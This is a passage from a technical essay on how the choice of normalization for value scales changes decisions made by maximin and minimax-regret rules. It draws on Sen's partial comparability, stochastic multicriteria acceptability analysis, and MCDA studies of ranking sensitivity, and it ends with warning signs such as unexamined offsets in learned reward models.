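| Range, with F on the list | A | A |
| z-scores, with F on the list | B | A |

E never wins, D wins only when it is treated as the status quo, and A wins only when F is on the list. An agent that sees no reason to protect D or to let F affect the scale is left with B and C. It shouldn't choose between them by counting the rows each one wins, since anyone could add rows by including more variants of the range or z-score normalization.

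### Sen's partial comparability

Reasoning from a set of admissible scales has a precedent in welfare economics. Amartya Sen observed that earlier work had concentrated on two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen (1970), *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, deals with the cases in between. For example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even if we don't know exactly how to convert between their welfare scales and his.

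Sen's planner has a set of admissible assignments of multipliers to people's welfare functions and ranks x above y only if x has the higher total under every one. This gives a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs unranked. The ranking is complete if only one assignment is admissible, but if all positive multipliers are allowed, the planner can rank only pairs in which one option is at least as good for everyone.

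Suppose k lies between 0.8 and 1.25 in the five-option example. Totals change linearly with k, so we only need to check the two ends.

| Total | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U + 0.8V | 10 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 8 |
| U + 1.25V | 10 | 14.5 | 15 | 12.25 | 12.5 |

Under maximin, B and C rank above A, D and E at both ends of the interval, but the order within each group changes. The agent can therefore reject A, D and E without choosing a unit. Minimax regret determines more of the ranking over the same interval. It ranks B first (tied with C only at k = 1.25), C second and D above E, so only A's position relative to D and E remains undetermined.

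### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses sampling to show whether an option wins on most of the admissible scales or only on a few, which the set of scales alone doesn't show. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) explains that the method draws a set of weights at random, ranks the options with those weights, and repeats this many times. An option's rank acceptability index for a given place is the share of draws in which it takes that place. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first, which shows a decision-maker what kind of weighting would justify choosing it.

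In the five-option example, let w be V's share of the total weight, so k = w/(1 − w). The table shows how often each option would come first in a very large sample.

| Rule and distribution | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, w uniform from 0 to 1 | 23% | 32% | 26% | 9% | 9% |
| Minimax regret, log k uniform, k from 0.1 to 10 | 24% | 31% | 28% | 17% | 0% |
| Minimax regret, k uniform from 0.1 to 10 | 2% | 10% | 33% | 56% | 0% |
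| Weighted sum, w uniform from 0 to 1 | 33% | 17% | 21% | 0% | 29% |

In the first row, the central weights put 39% on V for B and 69% for C. The second and third rows cover the same scales, but B wins most often in one and D in the other. Drawing k uniformly favors V, because more than half of the draws are above 4.5, where V counts heavily.

SMAA requires choosing a distribution over scales instead of a single scale. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats that distribution as preference information. An agent that adopted a worst-case rule because it had no credences in its hypotheses may also have no basis for a distribution over scales. It can still use the shares to describe the admissible set, but it can't treat them as probabilities that an option is right.

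Information about preferences makes the shares more meaningful. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) samples only value functions that agree with the decision-maker's stated preferences. If a designer who accepts minimax regret prefers B to C, k must be below 1.25. In the first row, this would raise B's share to 58% and A's to 42%, and reduce the others to zero. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) applies SMAA to the construction of the common scale itself.

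### How often the winner changes in practice

Most of the evidence comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, which ranks options such as suppliers or building sites on several criteria. Cabral and Schachner (2025), in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach*, cite earlier findings that the choice of normalization can alter 20–40% of final rankings. They ranked nine cryptocurrencies using three normalizations and two ways of combining the criteria. Bitcoin came first in four of the six runs, but Binance Coin came first in both runs that used range normalization. The rank correlation between any two runs was at least 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings. The top option can therefore change even when the correlation is high, and this is the only change that matters to an agent choosing a single action.

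Conversely, the ranking can change considerably while the top options stay the same. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026) applied seven normalizations to an artificial table of ten options and four criteria. It ranked the options with TOPSIS, a method that favours options close to the ideal point and far from the worst one. Some pairs of rankings had a correlation of only 0.48, yet the same two options stayed at the top under all seven normalizations. The option that moved most was excellent on one criterion and very poor on another. Halving its excellent score lowered its position by one to four places, depending on the normalization.

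*Analysis of normalization technique on multi objective preference analysis method* (Riandari, Hutagalung and Fachrizal, 2026) compares four normalizations on 18 options for tourism development, scored on eight criteria. The top two options were the same, in the same order, under all four normalizations, but third place changed. The paper recommends range normalization, partly because it separated the options most clearly. But wider gaps between scores aren't evidence that the options really differ more.

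Wątróbski, Bączkiewicz and Król (2023), in *Impact of Input Data Preparation on Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Results*, ran a larger test with 1,000 rounds of random tables, ranging from 5 options and 5 criteria to 20 of each. They compared five normalizations in each of three ranking methods. ARAS was the most stable method, with correlations mostly between 0.8 and 1 with the ranking from its usual normalization. Correlations were noticeably lower for CoCoSo. The researchers did not report how often the winner changed.

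The winner changed in one of the three case studies, but three studies are far too few to estimate a general rate, and none of them used maximin or minimax regret. A designer should therefore test the actual options and decision rule instead of relying on a typical rate.

### Taking the worst case over normalizations too

An agent that is cautious about values might want to be equally cautious about scales, and choose the option with the smallest maximum regret across all admissible normalizations. Without limits on the scales, this rule gives no guidance, because a large enough multiplier can make any nonzero regret as large as we like. Every option that isn't best under all the hypotheses therefore has an unlimited worst case. Maximin has the same problem with unlimited shifts, which can make any option's worst score as low as we like.

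Bounds make the worst case finite, but the result can depend on how we write them. Suppose k lies between 0.5 and 2. If we keep U fixed and vary V's multiplier, every option's worst case occurs at k = 2, so the agent picks C. If we keep V fixed and vary U's multiplier over the same ratios, the worst case occurs when U's multiplier is highest, at k = 0.5, so the agent picks B. If we let each multiplier vary separately between half and twice its original value, every regret doubles in the worst case, so the agent picks B, as it would with the original multipliers.

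The ratios used earlier avoid this problem. For each scale, the agent divides an option's worst regret by the smallest worst regret available on that scale, then picks the option whose largest ratio is lowest. When k ranges from 0.5 to 2, the agent picks B, whichever hypothesis we keep fixed. When k ranges from 1/3 to 3, the agent picks C, because B's largest ratio rises to 2 while C's stays at 1.67. The bounds therefore need their own justification, although a range is usually easier to defend than a single exchange rate.

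Lower bounds on the weights are as important as upper bounds. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* points out that upper limits on the weights achieve almost nothing if the lower limits are close to zero, because nearly any ratio between the weights is still possible.

### Warning signs

Some problems can be spotted before a full test, such as the same hypothesis giving every option its worst score. Maximin then picks the option that scores highest under that hypothesis, as it did with U after we added 10 to V. This can be reasonable, as when a robot's candidate reward functions differ only in their penalty for lava. But if the cause is an arbitrary zero, the other hypotheses have lost their influence for no reason.

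The choice is also suspect if a dominated option changes it, as F did on the range scale. *PEJWAK* (2026), which presents a ranking method of that name, tested this by adding an option that was worse than every existing one on all five criteria, which reversed the order of three pairs of existing options. Fixing the normalization bounds in advance prevents such reversals. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), duplicate options can cause them too, and a reversal doesn't by itself prove that a method is flawed. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) describes a related test, in which the analyst makes a losing option worse and checks that the winner stays the same.

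The result may depend on an offset that nobody has examined, especially when a designer takes the minimum of several learned reward models, because their training data don't determine the offsets. To check, the designer can add a constant to one model's scores, rerun the selection and record how large the constant must be to change the choice. If a small constant is enough and nothing in the data or the designer's intentions rules it out, the choice reflects the offset more than the values the models are supposed to represent.
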